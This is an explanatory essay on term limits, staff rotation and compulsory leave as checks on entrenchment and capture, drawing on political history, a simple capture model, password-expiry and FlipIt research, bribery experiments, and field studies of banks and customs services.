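# Term limits, mandatory rotation and designed turnover as checks on entrenchment

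## Entrenchment, capture and the ways of forcing turnover

Designed turnover means replacing an office-holder under a rule fixed in advance, regardless of performance. A president may have to step down after two terms, a bank clerk to hand over her accounts every few years, and a judge to retire at seventy, without anyone having to show that they did something wrong. Republics have used such rules since antiquity, and companies, regulators and courts use them today, mostly to guard against entrenchment and capture. A newer question is whether the same rules would work on AI systems that do an ongoing job, such as screening payments, since these can also become hard to replace.

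### Two different troubles

An office-holder is entrenched when removing them has become very difficult or impossible, however badly they perform. Long service alone is not entrenchment, since a mayor who has won six honest elections could still lose the seventh after one bad year. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the first president of Kazakhstan, is an example of an entrenched office-holder. In 2007 the country's parliament abolished the term limits that applied to him, and *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes him as amending the constitution to make himself president for life. He resigned in 2019, on a date he chose. A president can be entrenched in this way without serving a hidden patron.

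A captured office-holder serves a private interest, often one he is supposed to oversee, instead of doing his duty. For example, a meat inspector on a monthly contract might pass spoiled carcasses because the packing plant has promised his son a job. His department could let him go at the end of any month, but it keeps him because nobody there knows about the promise.

Entrenchment and capture reinforce each other. A bribe buys more from an official who will stay in post for twenty years, and an interest with a friend in office has good reason to keep him there. A time limit removes an entrenched president when the power to dismiss him has stopped working, and it moves a captured inspector on even if nobody has discovered the capture. Mashaw (2008), in a history of American administration, lists a version of this last point among the old arguments for rotation, that a government can shed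 ineffective staff without giving a cause.

Scheduled turnover also removes honest and able people. Ginsburg and colleagues call a term limit a precommitment. Voters accept in advance that they will lose some leaders they would want to keep, because they judge that removing every leader on schedule does more good overall.

### Four devices

A term limit caps how long, or how many times, one person may hold an office. A fixed term does not by itself force anyone out, because someone decides whether to renew it when it ends. Under a term limit, the office-holder must leave on reaching the cap, and voters choose the successor if the post is elected. In the United States, for example, the Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Some limits apply for life, while others allow the same person to return after a gap.

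Rotation moves a person out of a post on a schedule and has someone else take over the work. An inspector who rotates keeps his employer and pay but gets a different district. Managers usually decide who moves, when they move and who replaces them, so they can delay a friend's move or hurry a troublemaker's.

Under a fixed non-renewable term, the office-holder serves one term of set length and cannot serve another. Philippine presidents, for instance, serve a single six-year term. Voters choose the successor to an elected office, and the appointing body chooses the successor to an appointed one. *Presidential Terms and Tenure* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) counts 212 proposed amendments to the US Constitution for a six-year presidency between 1826 and 1996, most of which would have barred a second term. Supporters wanted a president who would not spend the first term campaigning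 for another. Critics answered that six years was too long for a failed president and too short for a good one.

A retirement age, common for judges, removes people when they reach a set age, and whoever holds the power of appointment fills the seat. It ensures that everyone eventually leaves, but they may serve for a long time first. If judges must retire at seventy, one appointed at forty-five serves twenty-five years and one appointed at sixty-two serves eight. The interval between scheduled replacements is more regular under the other devices.

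### What a forced departure cuts

The most obvious target of forced turnover is the relationship between an office-holder and an outside interest. Bribery is only part of the worry. In his first annual message to Congress, in December 1829 (reproduced by the Miller Center), Andrew Jackson conceded that long-serving officials might well refuse a bribe, but complained that they drift into "tolerating conduct from which an unpracticed man would revolt". Transferring the official breaks both the habit and the relationship, and the outside interest has to start again with a stranger who may say no. Dependence on another branch of government can do similar harm. Many delegates to the 1787 convention that wrote the United States Constitution feared that a president who hoped for re-election would court Congress at the expense of the national interest.

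Turnover also cuts accumulated power. A sitting president has money, appointees and name recognition. Ginsburg and colleagues add control of the political agenda, heavier press coverage and voters' status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an earlier choice without properly weighing the alternatives. Even without corruption, these advantages keep strong challengers out of the race. Simón Bolívar warned that a people gets used to obeying one man and he gets used to commanding them, though Bolívar later took power and changed his mind.

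The choice of limit depends a good deal on how quickly this power builds up. Ginsburg and colleagues found little evidence on this, but what they found suggests that incumbents gain most of their electoral advantage at the first re-election, with no clear growth afterwards. If so, a cap of three or four terms leaves most contests about as lopsided as before, and the case for it has to rest on advantages that do accumulate over the years, such as loyal appointees.

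Staying in office also helps officials conceal wrongdoing, because they keep the records that would prove it. Jackson told Congress of a fraud on the Treasury in which only the accused had the evidence, or even knew of the crime, until two years had passed. The court then held that a two-year time limit barred the prosecution. Jackson asked Congress to allow two years from the discovery of a fraud, or from the day the accused left office. A successor who takes over the records may find, through routine work, a fraud that would otherwise come to light only through an informer. Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* describes a similar precaution, in which incoming officers held the previous year's generals to bail until their accounts had passed an audit. It credits the rule to the early lawgiver Draco, though many historians doubt that passage.

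### What it costs

Each handover loses knowledge, working relationships and time, and newcomers make errors while they learn the job. David Hume objected in 1752 that the rotation scheme in James Harrington's *Oceana*, a plan for an ideal commonwealth, would keep throwing able men out of public employment. Alexander Hamilton worried that, in an emergency, the one person the country needed might be the one whom the rule had just forced out. Jackson thought turnover did little harm. He believed that the duties of public office were, or could be made, simple enough for any intelligent man to learn, and that the country lost more by long tenure than it gained by experience. His claim about simple duties may have been fair for a copying clerk in 1829, but it cannot settle the matter for every job.

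The chance of a second term also rewards good performance, so an official who cannot have one has less reason to perform well. The last-term effect is the change in an elected official's conduct once re-election is barred, and people have disagreed about its direction for more than two centuries. Gouverneur Morris argued at the 1787 convention that a president with one short term would hurry to get rich and might try to keep power by force. Supporters of limits expect a leader free of campaigning to attend to the public interest. According to the Congressional Research Service, Jimmy Carter thought a one-term president might have more moral authority, since nobody could accuse him of acting to win votes. Ginsburg and colleagues wrote in 2011 that scholars had hardly tested the point. They say most South Korean presidents limited to a single five-year term had engaged in massive corruption,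 but without a comparison to similar presidents who could run again, this is weak evidence about the cause.

Officials who must leave office need new jobs, so a rule meant to break their existing ties can create new ones. The likeliest employers are often the firms that the office affects, and an official with two years left may start trying to please them while still in office. Movement between public office and such firms is known as the revolving door. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which the law forbids former officials from taking certain jobs or making certain contacts. Officials may also be tempted by another public post. Jackson suggested that members of Congress who had officially taken part in choosing a president should not afterwards accept most appointments from him.

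### From Athens to Andrew Jackson

Athens had annual chief magistrates from an early date. By the fourth century BC, according to Aristotle, nobody could hold a civil office more than once, except for membership of the Council, which a citizen could hold twice. Athenians filled most routine posts and all five hundred Council seats by lot. The lottery mattered as much as the short terms, because anyone who wanted to capture next year's official could not know who he would be. It therefore also reduced inheritance, the chance that a captured office-holder is followed by a successor captured by the same interest.

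Athenians made exceptions for some offices. They elected their generals and let them serve any number of times. They also elected a few civil officers whose work presumably called for some competence, such as the superintendent of springs. As Ginsburg and colleagues explain, the Greek system was meant chiefly to let citizens take turns at ruling and being ruled, rather than to prevent capture. The fear of tyranny and the protection of electoral competition became the leading arguments later, in states too large for everyone to have a turn.

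Rome elected its two consuls for a year. Livy, in the 1912 translation of *Ab urbe condita*, his history of the city, reports fourth-century BC resolutions that barred anyone from returning to the same office within ten years or holding two offices at once, though he says he is unsure that the plebeians won all of this. The historian Theodor Mommsen, in the passage that appears as Elpenor's *Restrictions on the Election of Consuls and Censors*, thought the one-year term would mean nothing without some such rule, since a man who won every year's election would in effect be a permanent ruler. In 217 BC, with Hannibal's army in Italy, the Romans suspended the ten-year gap for as long as the war there lasted, which supports Hamilton's worry about emergencies.

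The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, combined several controls on delegates to Congress. Each state appointed its delegates annually and could recall them at any time, and nobody could serve more than three years in any six. The three-year cap applied even if nobody noticed a problem or acted to recall a delegate. Delegates could not hold a paid federal office at the same time, and the president of Congress could serve only one year in three. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 planned until late in its work to limit presidents to a single seven-year term, then dropped the bar on re-election. Thomas Jefferson considered this omission one of the Constitution's defects.

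From 1789 to 1829, Mashaw writes, presidents generally kept federal officials below the top ranks in office unless they proved incompetent or corrupt, and sons sometimes followed fathers into the same post. Jackson objected that this treated public office as property. He argued that no citizen had more right to a government job than another, and he asked Congress to apply the existing four-year limit on certain appointments to more offices.

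That law dated from 1820, and American Heritage notes that James Monroe and John Quincy Adams had both declined to use it to appoint their political friends. Jackson reversed that policy. He could do so because the four-year appointments were not term limits. The president could renew an appointment or let it lapse, and he picked the replacement. Nelson's *Officeholding and Powerwielding* describes how subordinate offices became rewards for service to the new national parties. Macmillan's *Jackson's Agenda* quotes William Marcy, a New York ally of Jackson, defending the practice with the phrase "to the victor belong the spoils of the enemy", which gave the spoils system its name. Jackson put a wartime friend, Samuel Swartwout, in charge of the New York customs house, and Swartwout was later accused of embezzling more than $1 million, according to EBSCO's *Spoils system*.

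Mashaw sees no reason to doubt Jackson's sincerity, and he adds that the spoils system did not wholly destroy the integrity of the public service. But the service did lose effectiveness and prestige. Jackson had broken up a class of officials who treated their posts as their own, but their replacements owed those posts to a party. By the 1850s office-holders were paying political contributions on a schedule that rose with their salaries, much like a progressive tax.

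### What to ask of any device

Jackson's experiment ended some old attachments but created a new one, to the party, which a count of departures would not have shown. Testing whether the other devices reduce capture therefore requires evidence of whom office-holders serve before and after the change.

Better results after a replacement are weak evidence that turnover reduced capture, because turnover can improve performance for other reasons. A fresh auditor may catch a mistake that a tired one overlooked, and a new clerk may simply work harder. Both improvements are worth having, but neither shows that the predecessor was captured.

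When office-holders come and go, power tends to shift to those who stay, such as the permanent staff who know the files, a lobbyist who has outlasted five chairmen, the party that draws up the list of candidates, or a family like the Medici, who governed Florence for decades through other men who held office for short terms.

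## How often to replace an office-holder, and what the successor inherits

Any scheme of designed turnover must set how often office-holders are replaced. Frequent handovers lose knowledge and money, but infrequent ones leave a captured official in place for longer. A small model, with invented numbers and not taken from any published result, illustrates this tradeoff.

### The best interval

Suppose a city employs one building inspector at a time, and each inspector starts out honest. A local developer captures honest inspectors at a rate of k = 0.1 a year, or roughly a one-in-ten chance each year. A captured inspector stays captured until he leaves, and nobody at city hall can tell. He does one unit of harm a year (h = 1). Each handover does as much harm as three months of capture (c = 0.25). The city replaces its inspector every T years.

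Handovers then cost c/T a year. If kT is small, the chance that the developer succeeds at some point in a term is about kT. He is about as likely to succeed early as late, so on average he gets half the term, or T/2 years. A term therefore contains about kT × T/2 captured years, which is kT/2 for each year of the term. The total yearly cost is about

c/T + hkT/2

A longer term shrinks the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest where the two parts are equal, at T = √(2c/(hk)). With the numbers above, that is √5, or about 2.2 years, and the yearly cost is about 0.22. (Without the approximation, the best interval is about 2.4 years.)

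Because of the square root, a bad guess about k does limited damage. If capture is four times as likely as the city thought, the best interval only halves. Engineers rely on this when they test backup equipment, which can fail without anyone noticing. *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981) derives the same formula for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with hidden faults in place of capture. The drawback of a test is that it puts the equipment out of action for a time. In one example the best interval is 447 hours, but anything from 287 to 697 hours leaves the equipment unavailable at most 10% more of the time. In the same proportions, the city could choose anything from about 1.4 to 3.5 years, so it can tell that two years is better than twenty without a precise estimate of k.

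The formula assumes that the capture is hidden. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a set of MIT lecture notes, also covers the case in which operators see and repair each failure. By that calculation, if the city could detect and dismiss a captured inspector within six months on average, he would be captured about 5% of the time without any scheduled replacement. Fixed terms of 2.2 years without detection leave him captured about 10% of the time, so scheduled turnover is a fairly inefficient substitute for detection.

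### When the successor is captured too

So far every new inspector has started honest. But the developer may have a say in the appointment, or the old inspector may introduce his replacement to his friends. Let q, the inheritance, be the chance that a captured inspector's successor is captured from the first day. Assume an honest inspector's successor always starts honest.

If inspectors are captured at a constant rate k per year, one who starts honest has probability p = 1 − e^(−kT) of being captured by the end of a T-year term. For k = 0.1 and five-year terms, p is about 0.39.

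Now let s be the long-run share of terms that begin captured. A term ends captured if it began that way, or if it began honestly and the developer succeeded later. The chance of one or the other is s + (1 − s)p. The next term begins captured with q times that chance. In the long run this share settles down and is the same from one term to the next, so

s = q[s + (1 − s)p]

and solving for s gives

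s = qp/(1 − q(1 − p))

An office-holder who is captured at the start of a term stays captured throughout it, while one who starts honest is captured for an average share u = 1 − p/(kT) of the term, which is 21% for a five-year term. (The approximation kT/2 gives 25%, and it becomes less accurate as terms get longer.) The total share of time spent captured is s + (1 − s)u.

| Inheritance (q) | Terms that begin captured | Time spent captured |
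|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

An honest spell lasts ten years on average, whatever q is, but the length of a spell of capture depends on q. If q is 0, the first handover always ends the capture, after 2.7 years on average. If q is 0.9, ending it takes ten handovers on average, and the developer keeps the office for nearly 48 years. If q is 1, capture never ends once it has begun, even though the city keeps paying for handovers.

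Turnover therefore does little to prevent capture when the successor inherits it, and replacing people faster is a poor remedy. With q at 0.9, a city that replaces its inspector every year still has a captured one 49% of the time. With q at 0.5, five-year terms would lower that to 44% with only a fifth as many handovers. A city in this position would do better to change who picks the inspector than to shorten his term.

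### Old passwords and new ones

It is hard to measure what successors inherit in public office, since few captured officials admit that they are captured. Passwords are easier to study. Many organisations make people change their passwords every few months so that a thief who has secretly learned one loses access. This is designed turnover, but the person giving up the old password also chooses the new one.

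Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested how well forced password changes worked at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months and barred people from reusing one within a year. They studied 7,752 defunct accounts used between 2004 and 2009. For each account, they took an old password they had already cracked and tried to work out a later one from it. Their program made small edits, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2", and learned from other accounts which edits to try first.

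The program found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average. This assumes a thief who can make unlimited guesses, for example against a copied encrypted file. A live login page would soon lock a thief out, but the program needed fewer than five guesses on average for 17% of accounts. Where the owner had made such edits before, its success rate with unlimited guesses rose to 63%.

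Even passwords that were hard to guess from scratch could often be guessed from the ones they replaced. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts by estimated password strength, the program succeeded in 54% of the weakest fifth and 40% of the strongest fifth. Similarly, an appointing body could check a new inspector's qualifications thoroughly and still miss that his predecessor had recommended him.

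The 41% only approximates q. The later password was not always the immediate successor, and the study only used accounts in which the researchers had cracked at least one password, so careless owners were probably overrepresented. But the researchers tried a limited set of edits, and a more patient thief would have guessed more passwords. The result still undermines the usual case for expiry. Zhang and colleagues suggested that organisations might drop forced changes and ask for one much stronger password instead.

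### An opponent who watches the calendar

The developer in the model succeeds at random, but a real one can plan. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) treats this problem as a game about computer security. A defender and an attacker compete for control of something such as a password or a server, and either can seize it at any moment by making a move. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus a penalty for their moves, averaged over time.

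If the defender and a deliberate attacker both move at regular intervals, the attacker less often, and neither knows the other's dates, the defender's best interval follows the same square-root formula as the inspector's. The attacker's rate of moves replaces k.

It fails when the attacker can find out when the last reset happened. If the defender resets on a fixed schedule, the attacker then knows every future reset date and can move immediately after each one. He ends up in control nearly all the time, while the defender keeps spending resources on resets that do almost nothing. This assumption is realistic for passwords, because a thief notices when a stolen one stops working.

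Cities usually announce appointments, so the developer also knows when the new inspector starts and could invite him to lunch in the first week. The developer could also, without corrupting anyone, hold back a dubious application until a strict inspector's term ends. But winning a person over takes time, whereas a move in FlipIt takes effect at once, so the developer is unlikely to control almost the whole term the way the attacker does.

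One defence is to reset so often that attacking stops being worthwhile. If capturing an inspector costs the developer as much as three years of control is worth to him, and inspectors move every two years, he loses money even if he captures one on the first day. The inspector model leaves this out because it keeps k the same however short the term is. A laboratory bribery game, described below with the rotation of officials, tests how people respond in practice. Frequent resets are worthwhile only if a reset takes the defender fewer resources than an attack takes the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise making resets easy, for example by running servers as virtual machines that staff can quickly rebuild from a clean copy. For an office, that might mean keeping good records so that a newcomer can take over without weeks of explanation.

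The other defence is to make the timing random. If the chance of a reset is the same every day, the attacker can't use the date of the last reset to predict the next. The drawback is that some officials will, by luck, stay much longer than average. In the inspector model, random terms averaging 2.2 years leave the office captured about 18% of the time, against 10% with fixed terms. Van Dijk and colleagues prove more generally that even spacing does better than random intervals of the same average length if the opponent has no information about when the resets come. Fixed terms are therefore better when capture arises by chance, but random terms are better when an opponent is watching.

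A compromise is to wait for a fixed period after each reset and then choose the next date at random. In simulations against a watching attacker, this raised the defender's score by 15% to 140% compared with purely random timing. An inspector might be guaranteed eighteen months in the post and then be moved in any month after that. He would have time to learn the job, and the developer could not count on any particular date. Under the Athenian lottery, by contrast, people knew when the next official would arrive but not who he would be.

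### What the model leaves out

Capture probably does not occur at a constant rate. A friendship between an inspector and a developer may take years to become corrupt, in which case k rises with time and the argument for moving inspectors on is stronger. But a newcomer who does not know the building code may depend on the developer's engineers from his first week. If most captures happen that way, each handover creates a new opportunity for capture, and rotation could increase it. The last-term effect suggests that conduct may also change as the end of a term approaches.

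The loss from a handover varies too. It may be small when replacing someone who checks fire exits and very large when replacing the only person who understands a city's flood defences. With the same k and h, raising c from 0.25 to 1 doubles the best interval to about 4.5 years. The model also leaves out any improvement in an honest official's work after the first few months, which would be another reason to wait longer before replacing them.

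More seriously, the model assumes that the official leaves when his time is up. It therefore doesn't cover an entrenched president who can abolish the rule, or a manager who can exempt a friend from it. Random dates could make such exemptions harder to spot, since the manager could always claim that his friend had stayed because of the draw, though a public draw would help with that.

Many offices also have more than one holder. If two inspectors must both sign a permit, the developer needs to capture both, and it matters whether the city replaces them together. Golay analyzes a similar case with two backup generators, either of which can keep the power on. Testing them at alternating times, instead of one straight after the other, cuts the average chance that both are down at once by about three-eighths, because they are never both long overdue for a test. The calculation assumes that the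 generators fail independently, but one captured inspector may well recruit the other.

Researchers have extended FlipIt in similar directions. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes FlipThem, a version with several resources in which the attacker must seize either all of them or just one, depending on the rules. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game between attacker and defender. Insiders matter for the inspector too, because q is fixed in the model but may depend on who stays behind. If a permanent deputy trains each new inspector and works for the developer, q will stay close to 1 however often the city replaces inspectors.

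## Rotating officials and bank staff

In the inspector model, capture happens at a steady rate, and the way it happens doesn't matter. In practice, no court will enforce an agreement to exchange a bribe for a permit. If the developer pays first, the inspector can keep the money and refuse the permit, and the developer can't easily report him to the police. The inspector usually keeps his word because he expects more bribes, and rotation makes those less likely.

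### Why a bribe needs a future

Suppose the developer pays before each decision. An inspector who keeps the money and does nothing saves himself the trouble and risk of approving a bad building. Call this gain g. The developer then stops paying, so the inspector loses the surplus v that the deal would have brought him in every later round. Let d be the weight he gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 because people prefer money now, and because the deal could end for other reasons. To him, the later rounds are worth vd + vd² + vd³ and so on, which adds up to vd/(1 − d). The deal therefore holds if

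g ≤ vd/(1 − d)

With v = 1, g = 3 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so the inspector would lose three times what he gains by cheating the developer.

Suppose that after each round the city moves the inspector with probability r. He collects the next round's surplus only if he is still in the post, so d becomes d(1 − r). If r is 0.1, the later rounds are worth about 4.3 and he still keeps his word. Once r exceeds 1/6, they are worth less than 3 and he does better to keep the money and break his word. The developer can work this out, so he has no reason to pay the first bribe.

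A one-in-six chance means an average stay of six rounds. Each round is one dealing between the two men, and could represent a year or a day. If they deal so often that d is close to 1, the average stay has to be shorter than about four dealings. A customs broker who files papers every day would reach four dealings within a week, and no government can relocate its officers weekly. Many customs administrations therefore also assign each declaration to an officer at random.

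The deal is also harder to break if the favour is only a small burden to the official, since he then gains little by withholding it. With g = 1, rotation works only if r is above 0.44.

In theory, a transfer date that both sides know in advance should stop bribery altogether. The inspector has nothing to lose by cheating in the last round, so the developer will not pay then. The inspector then has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. But people seldom reason this far ahead, and some bribes do not depend on repeated dealings. For example, cities have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the Games, though a city and a member may never deal with each other again.

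### Bribery in the laboratory

In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts exposed to corruption. There was no clear evidence that rotation would work, so Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested it on students at the University of Bonn. A journal published the study in 2004.

Each player was either a firm or an official, though the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. In each of thirty rounds, a firm could offer its official between one and nine talers, the experiment's currency, after paying a fee of two. An official who accepted received three times the amount. She then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and her 30. A manipulated decision also took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session, so the group lost more than the pair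 could gain. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose everything they had earned.

If one player paid a bribe of six talers and the official manipulated the decision, each ended the round with 48 talers, compared with 36 if both stayed honest. In the formula's terms, an official gained 6 by taking such a bribe and deciding honestly, but risked losing 12 in every later round, so a pair who stayed together had good reason to keep the deal going.

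Abbink compared 54 students whom the computer re-matched every round with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment he had run with two colleagues. The average offer was 2.93 talers in the fixed pairs and 1.65 among the re-matched players. Officials manipulated 43.3% of decisions in the fixed pairs and 14.3% under re-matching. This was partly because firms offered less, but re-matched officials also returned the favour less often when they got an offer, though they were no more likely to refuse the money.

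These results fit the theory only loosely. Everyone knew that the game would end after thirty rounds, so perfectly selfish and far-sighted players would not have bribed anyone, even in fixed pairs. The re-matched players could not recognise one another, yet officials still manipulated one decision in seven, evidently because some people return a favour even to a stranger.

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren 2020) reports similar experiments in the two countries. In both, rotated officials were more likely to take a bribe and give nothing back. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. The change among Chinese firms was not statistically significant. Bühren discusses norms of trust and reciprocity as an explanation. This is plausible, but an insignificant result in one country does not establish that the two countries differ.

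In another version of the game, the officials had committed themselves to returning any bribe they accepted. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, found that rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and so made fewer bad decisions. Firms kept offering bribes that officials rarely accepted, which Fišar and colleagues consider consistent with players who tend towards the better option but make mistakes. If real firms behave the same way, a ministry that rotates its staff could see as many attempted bribes as before, and this would not mean that rotation had failed.

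How often to rotate is less clear. The formula implies that faster rotation should work better, but an earlier Czech experiment, *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool*, found no effect from the number of periods between rotations. People may respond more to rotation itself than to its speed, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

Almost nothing changed in the laboratory except the matching, so the fall in bribery probably came from breaking up the pairs. But we can't tell from the experiment how large the fall would be in a tax office. The Bonn students did not know that the game represented bribery, which may have eased their consciences, and no official could report a firm that tried to bribe her. Governments also don't replace their staff after every decision. Most importantly, the players had no colleagues, so nobody could introduce a newcomer to the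 old clients or pay a manager for a better post. The field evidence suggests that these are the main ways rotation fails.

### Exposure by the successor

Rotation can be useful even if nobody has offered a bribe, because a successor may uncover what an official has hidden. Officials who expect this may also behave differently before they leave.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008; journal version 2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied this at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated its risk of default every month, from 1 (safest) to 5. A bad rating therefore reflected on her own earlier advice. The bank's rules recommended that no officer stay with the same firm for more than three years.

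The bank often moved failing firms to a specialist in bad debts, so comparing firms before and after a change of officer would be misleading. Hertzberg and colleagues instead looked at what happened as the three-year mark approached, comparing the ratings that 100 officers gave 1,248 firms with those that other banks gave the same firms.

At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, a rating of 2 indicated no higher risk of default than a rating of 1, the safe end of the scale, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, with rotation imminent, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points. The bank also had a computer formula that rated firms from their accounts and repayment records. Its ratings did not change in the same way, so changes in the firms themselves probably did not cause the improvement. The officers' ratings also improved when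 the officer ended up staying past the third year, so the prospect of being replaced was enough to improve them.

Career records suggest why loan officers reported problems before rotating out. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor could report bad news in her first six months without harming her own career. An officer with a bad loan was therefore better off reporting it before she left. Rotation made no difference to the oldest quarter of officers, perhaps because their reputations were already settled.

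This is much better evidence of how employees behave than the laboratory games, but it comes from one bank and concerns embarrassment rather than bribery. Officers also hid bad news for about two years before the approaching deadline changed their minds. A random rotation date might spread the pressure more evenly over the posting, although the pressure would be weaker at the end. The threat also works only if the successor is independent, because an officer who can hand her firms to a friend has little to fear.

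The bank must also be able to tell who was at fault for a bad loan. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, point out that much of what a loan officer knows is soft information, such as an impression of whether a borrower is honest, which nobody else can verify. If a loan goes bad soon after a handover, the old and new officers can blame each other, so both have less reason to make an effort. The researchers found in loan records that rotation can make performance worse.

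Many banks also make staff in sensitive jobs take leave. The US Federal Reserve's 1996 guidance recommends that employees such as traders and those who transfer money spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties, with no electronic access, while someone else does their work. A clerk who hides a theft by altering the accounts every few days cannot do so during those weeks, and the stand-in will take the call if a customer notices a wrong balance.

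An organisation loses far less experience through compulsory leave than through rotation, because the employee comes back. For the same reason, compulsory leave does little to break up a bribery deal, which can resume a fortnight later. It is also less likely to expose poor judgement than to expose a theft that needs constant attention. A stand-in has little time to reassess a portfolio of loans and may not want to embarrass a colleague who will soon be back.

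### Rotation in customs

Customs officers make decisions that are valuable to the owners of goods, often at remote border posts where managers cannot watch them. In 2016, 13 of 20 countries reporting to a G20 working group said they rotated customs staff. The usual posting in the European Union is five years, while Ukraine announced monthly rotation for its mobile anti-corruption units. These figures come from *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* (Bergin, 2023), a review for the U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk.

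Bergin found that support for rotation came almost entirely from economic models and laboratory experiments. In one of the few reports from the field, Moldova's customs service said it rotated 168 people in the second half of 2002. After it replaced 80% of the staff in the town of Cahul, the office there collected more in one week than in the whole previous month. In Kenya, about 70% of 107 people working in customs agreed that rotation had helped revenue. Neither result is strong, because a customs service has an interest in praising its own reform, and newcomers who know headquarters is watching may be careful for a week and then relax.

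Rotation also reportedly failed in Serbia in the 1990s, because corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. In the bribery formula, moving an official lowers d only if he loses the surplus when he leaves. If the same network has a place for him at the next crossing, he loses very little. In Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation reportedly failed to stop bribery in one customs division, which had copied its methods from other divisions.

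Customs brokers, who handle the paperwork for importers, can cause a similar problem. An importer with only a few shipments a year may not find it worthwhile to befriend each new officer, but a broker who stays in the port can do so and sell the connection to dozens of importers. Bergin describes an economic model by Bayar in which rotation can increase corruption for this reason, unless officers move so often that befriending them isn't worthwhile even for brokers.

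### How Madagascar's customs staff got around random assignment

The best field study comes from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, where about 16 inspectors each oversaw the collection of some $17 million in tax a year. The customs computer was supposed to assign each new declaration to the inspector on duty who had the fewest waiting. This should have paired inspectors with brokers almost at random, so that a broker could not count on getting a friendly inspector.

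*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) compared how often each inspector and broker met with how often they would have met by chance. About 10% of declarations involved pairs who met far more often than chance would predict. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to record fraud. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port would have collected 3% more tax without the scheme. In any half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses.

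The researchers did not observe any bribes, but they infer that brokers paid computer staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted. Later events support this inference. In November 2017 the customs service handed the random assignment to an outside company, GasyNet, and the excess meetings almost disappeared. Within months, customs computer staff appear to have got around the change by switching off, for short periods, the trigger that sent declarations to GasyNet, withholding 7.2% of them. The withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors whom the same brokers had met too often before the reform.

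This suggests that bribery at the port depended on particular relationships. A broker who could bribe any inspector would not have needed to pay for a specific one. Inspectors who had been at the port longer were also more likely to take part, as supporters of moving inspectors between ports would expect. But the relationships survived months of almost random assignment, so a short interruption was not enough to end them.

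The evidence from Toamasina is also a reason to distrust reports like Moldova's that judge rotation by revenue. Manipulation had brought the most corrupt inspectors in Toamasina the most valuable shipments, so they collected more tax per declaration than their more honest colleagues and would have ranked highest if managers had judged staff by revenue.

The managers who allowed the study and ordered the reform took a risk. In a World Bank blog post, Fernandes, Raballand and Chalendard call for political backing and protection from retaliation for staff who carry out such reforms.

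### Who decides the transfers

A rotation scheme gives somebody the power to decide who goes where, and that person can profit from it. Bergin cites a study of Benin in which customs officers paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took more bribes once they arrived, partly to recover what they had spent. In Mexico, a customs official sold a secret rotation schedule to organised criminals, who could then tell which officers would be working where. Keeping rotation dates secret helps against an attacker who watches the calendar, but not if the official who keeps the schedule can be bribed.

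Superiors can also use transfers to punish subordinates, including those who refuse to take part in corruption. Romania repealed compulsory rotation for sensitive public posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with its use as a punishment under communism. In a study of the Turkish police, most respondents thought managers applied the rotation policy unfairly. One officer admitted getting a false medical report to avoid a move that he believed his superiors had planned for political reasons.

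The best evidence of political control through transfers comes from India. The constitution prevents state politicians from dismissing or demoting officers of the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, but politicians can move them between important and unimportant posts. Iyer and Mani (2012), in *Traveling Agents*, followed 2,800 officers between 1980 and 2004. In a given year, an officer had a 53% chance of being moved. The average stay in a post was 16 months, although official bodies had recommended three to five years.

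Officials were moved often, but the timing followed politics rather than a fixed schedule. Transfers rose when a state got a new Chief Minister, the head of its government. An earlier paper, *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?* (Iyer and Mani, 2007), found that transfers also increased in election years, mostly because incoming governments moved officials rather than because incumbents were trying to influence the vote.

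The transfers also gave officers a reason to please politicians. Officers from the same caste as the Chief Minister's party base were more likely to get important posts. The most able recruits faced fewer political transfers, but over their careers they were no more likely than others to hold important posts. A young officer could therefore get ahead by becoming good at the job or by being loyal to a party, and Iyer and Mani argue that the second route leads some officers to neglect their skills. Rules against dismissal were meant to keep officers independent, but politicians' power to transfer them undid much of that protection.

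Moves at this rate would not necessarily stop local bribery either. If an officer deals with a contractor once a month, an average stay of 16 months means r is about 0.06, well below the 0.17 needed to break the deal in the example above. Such officers could end up serving both a politician and a contractor.

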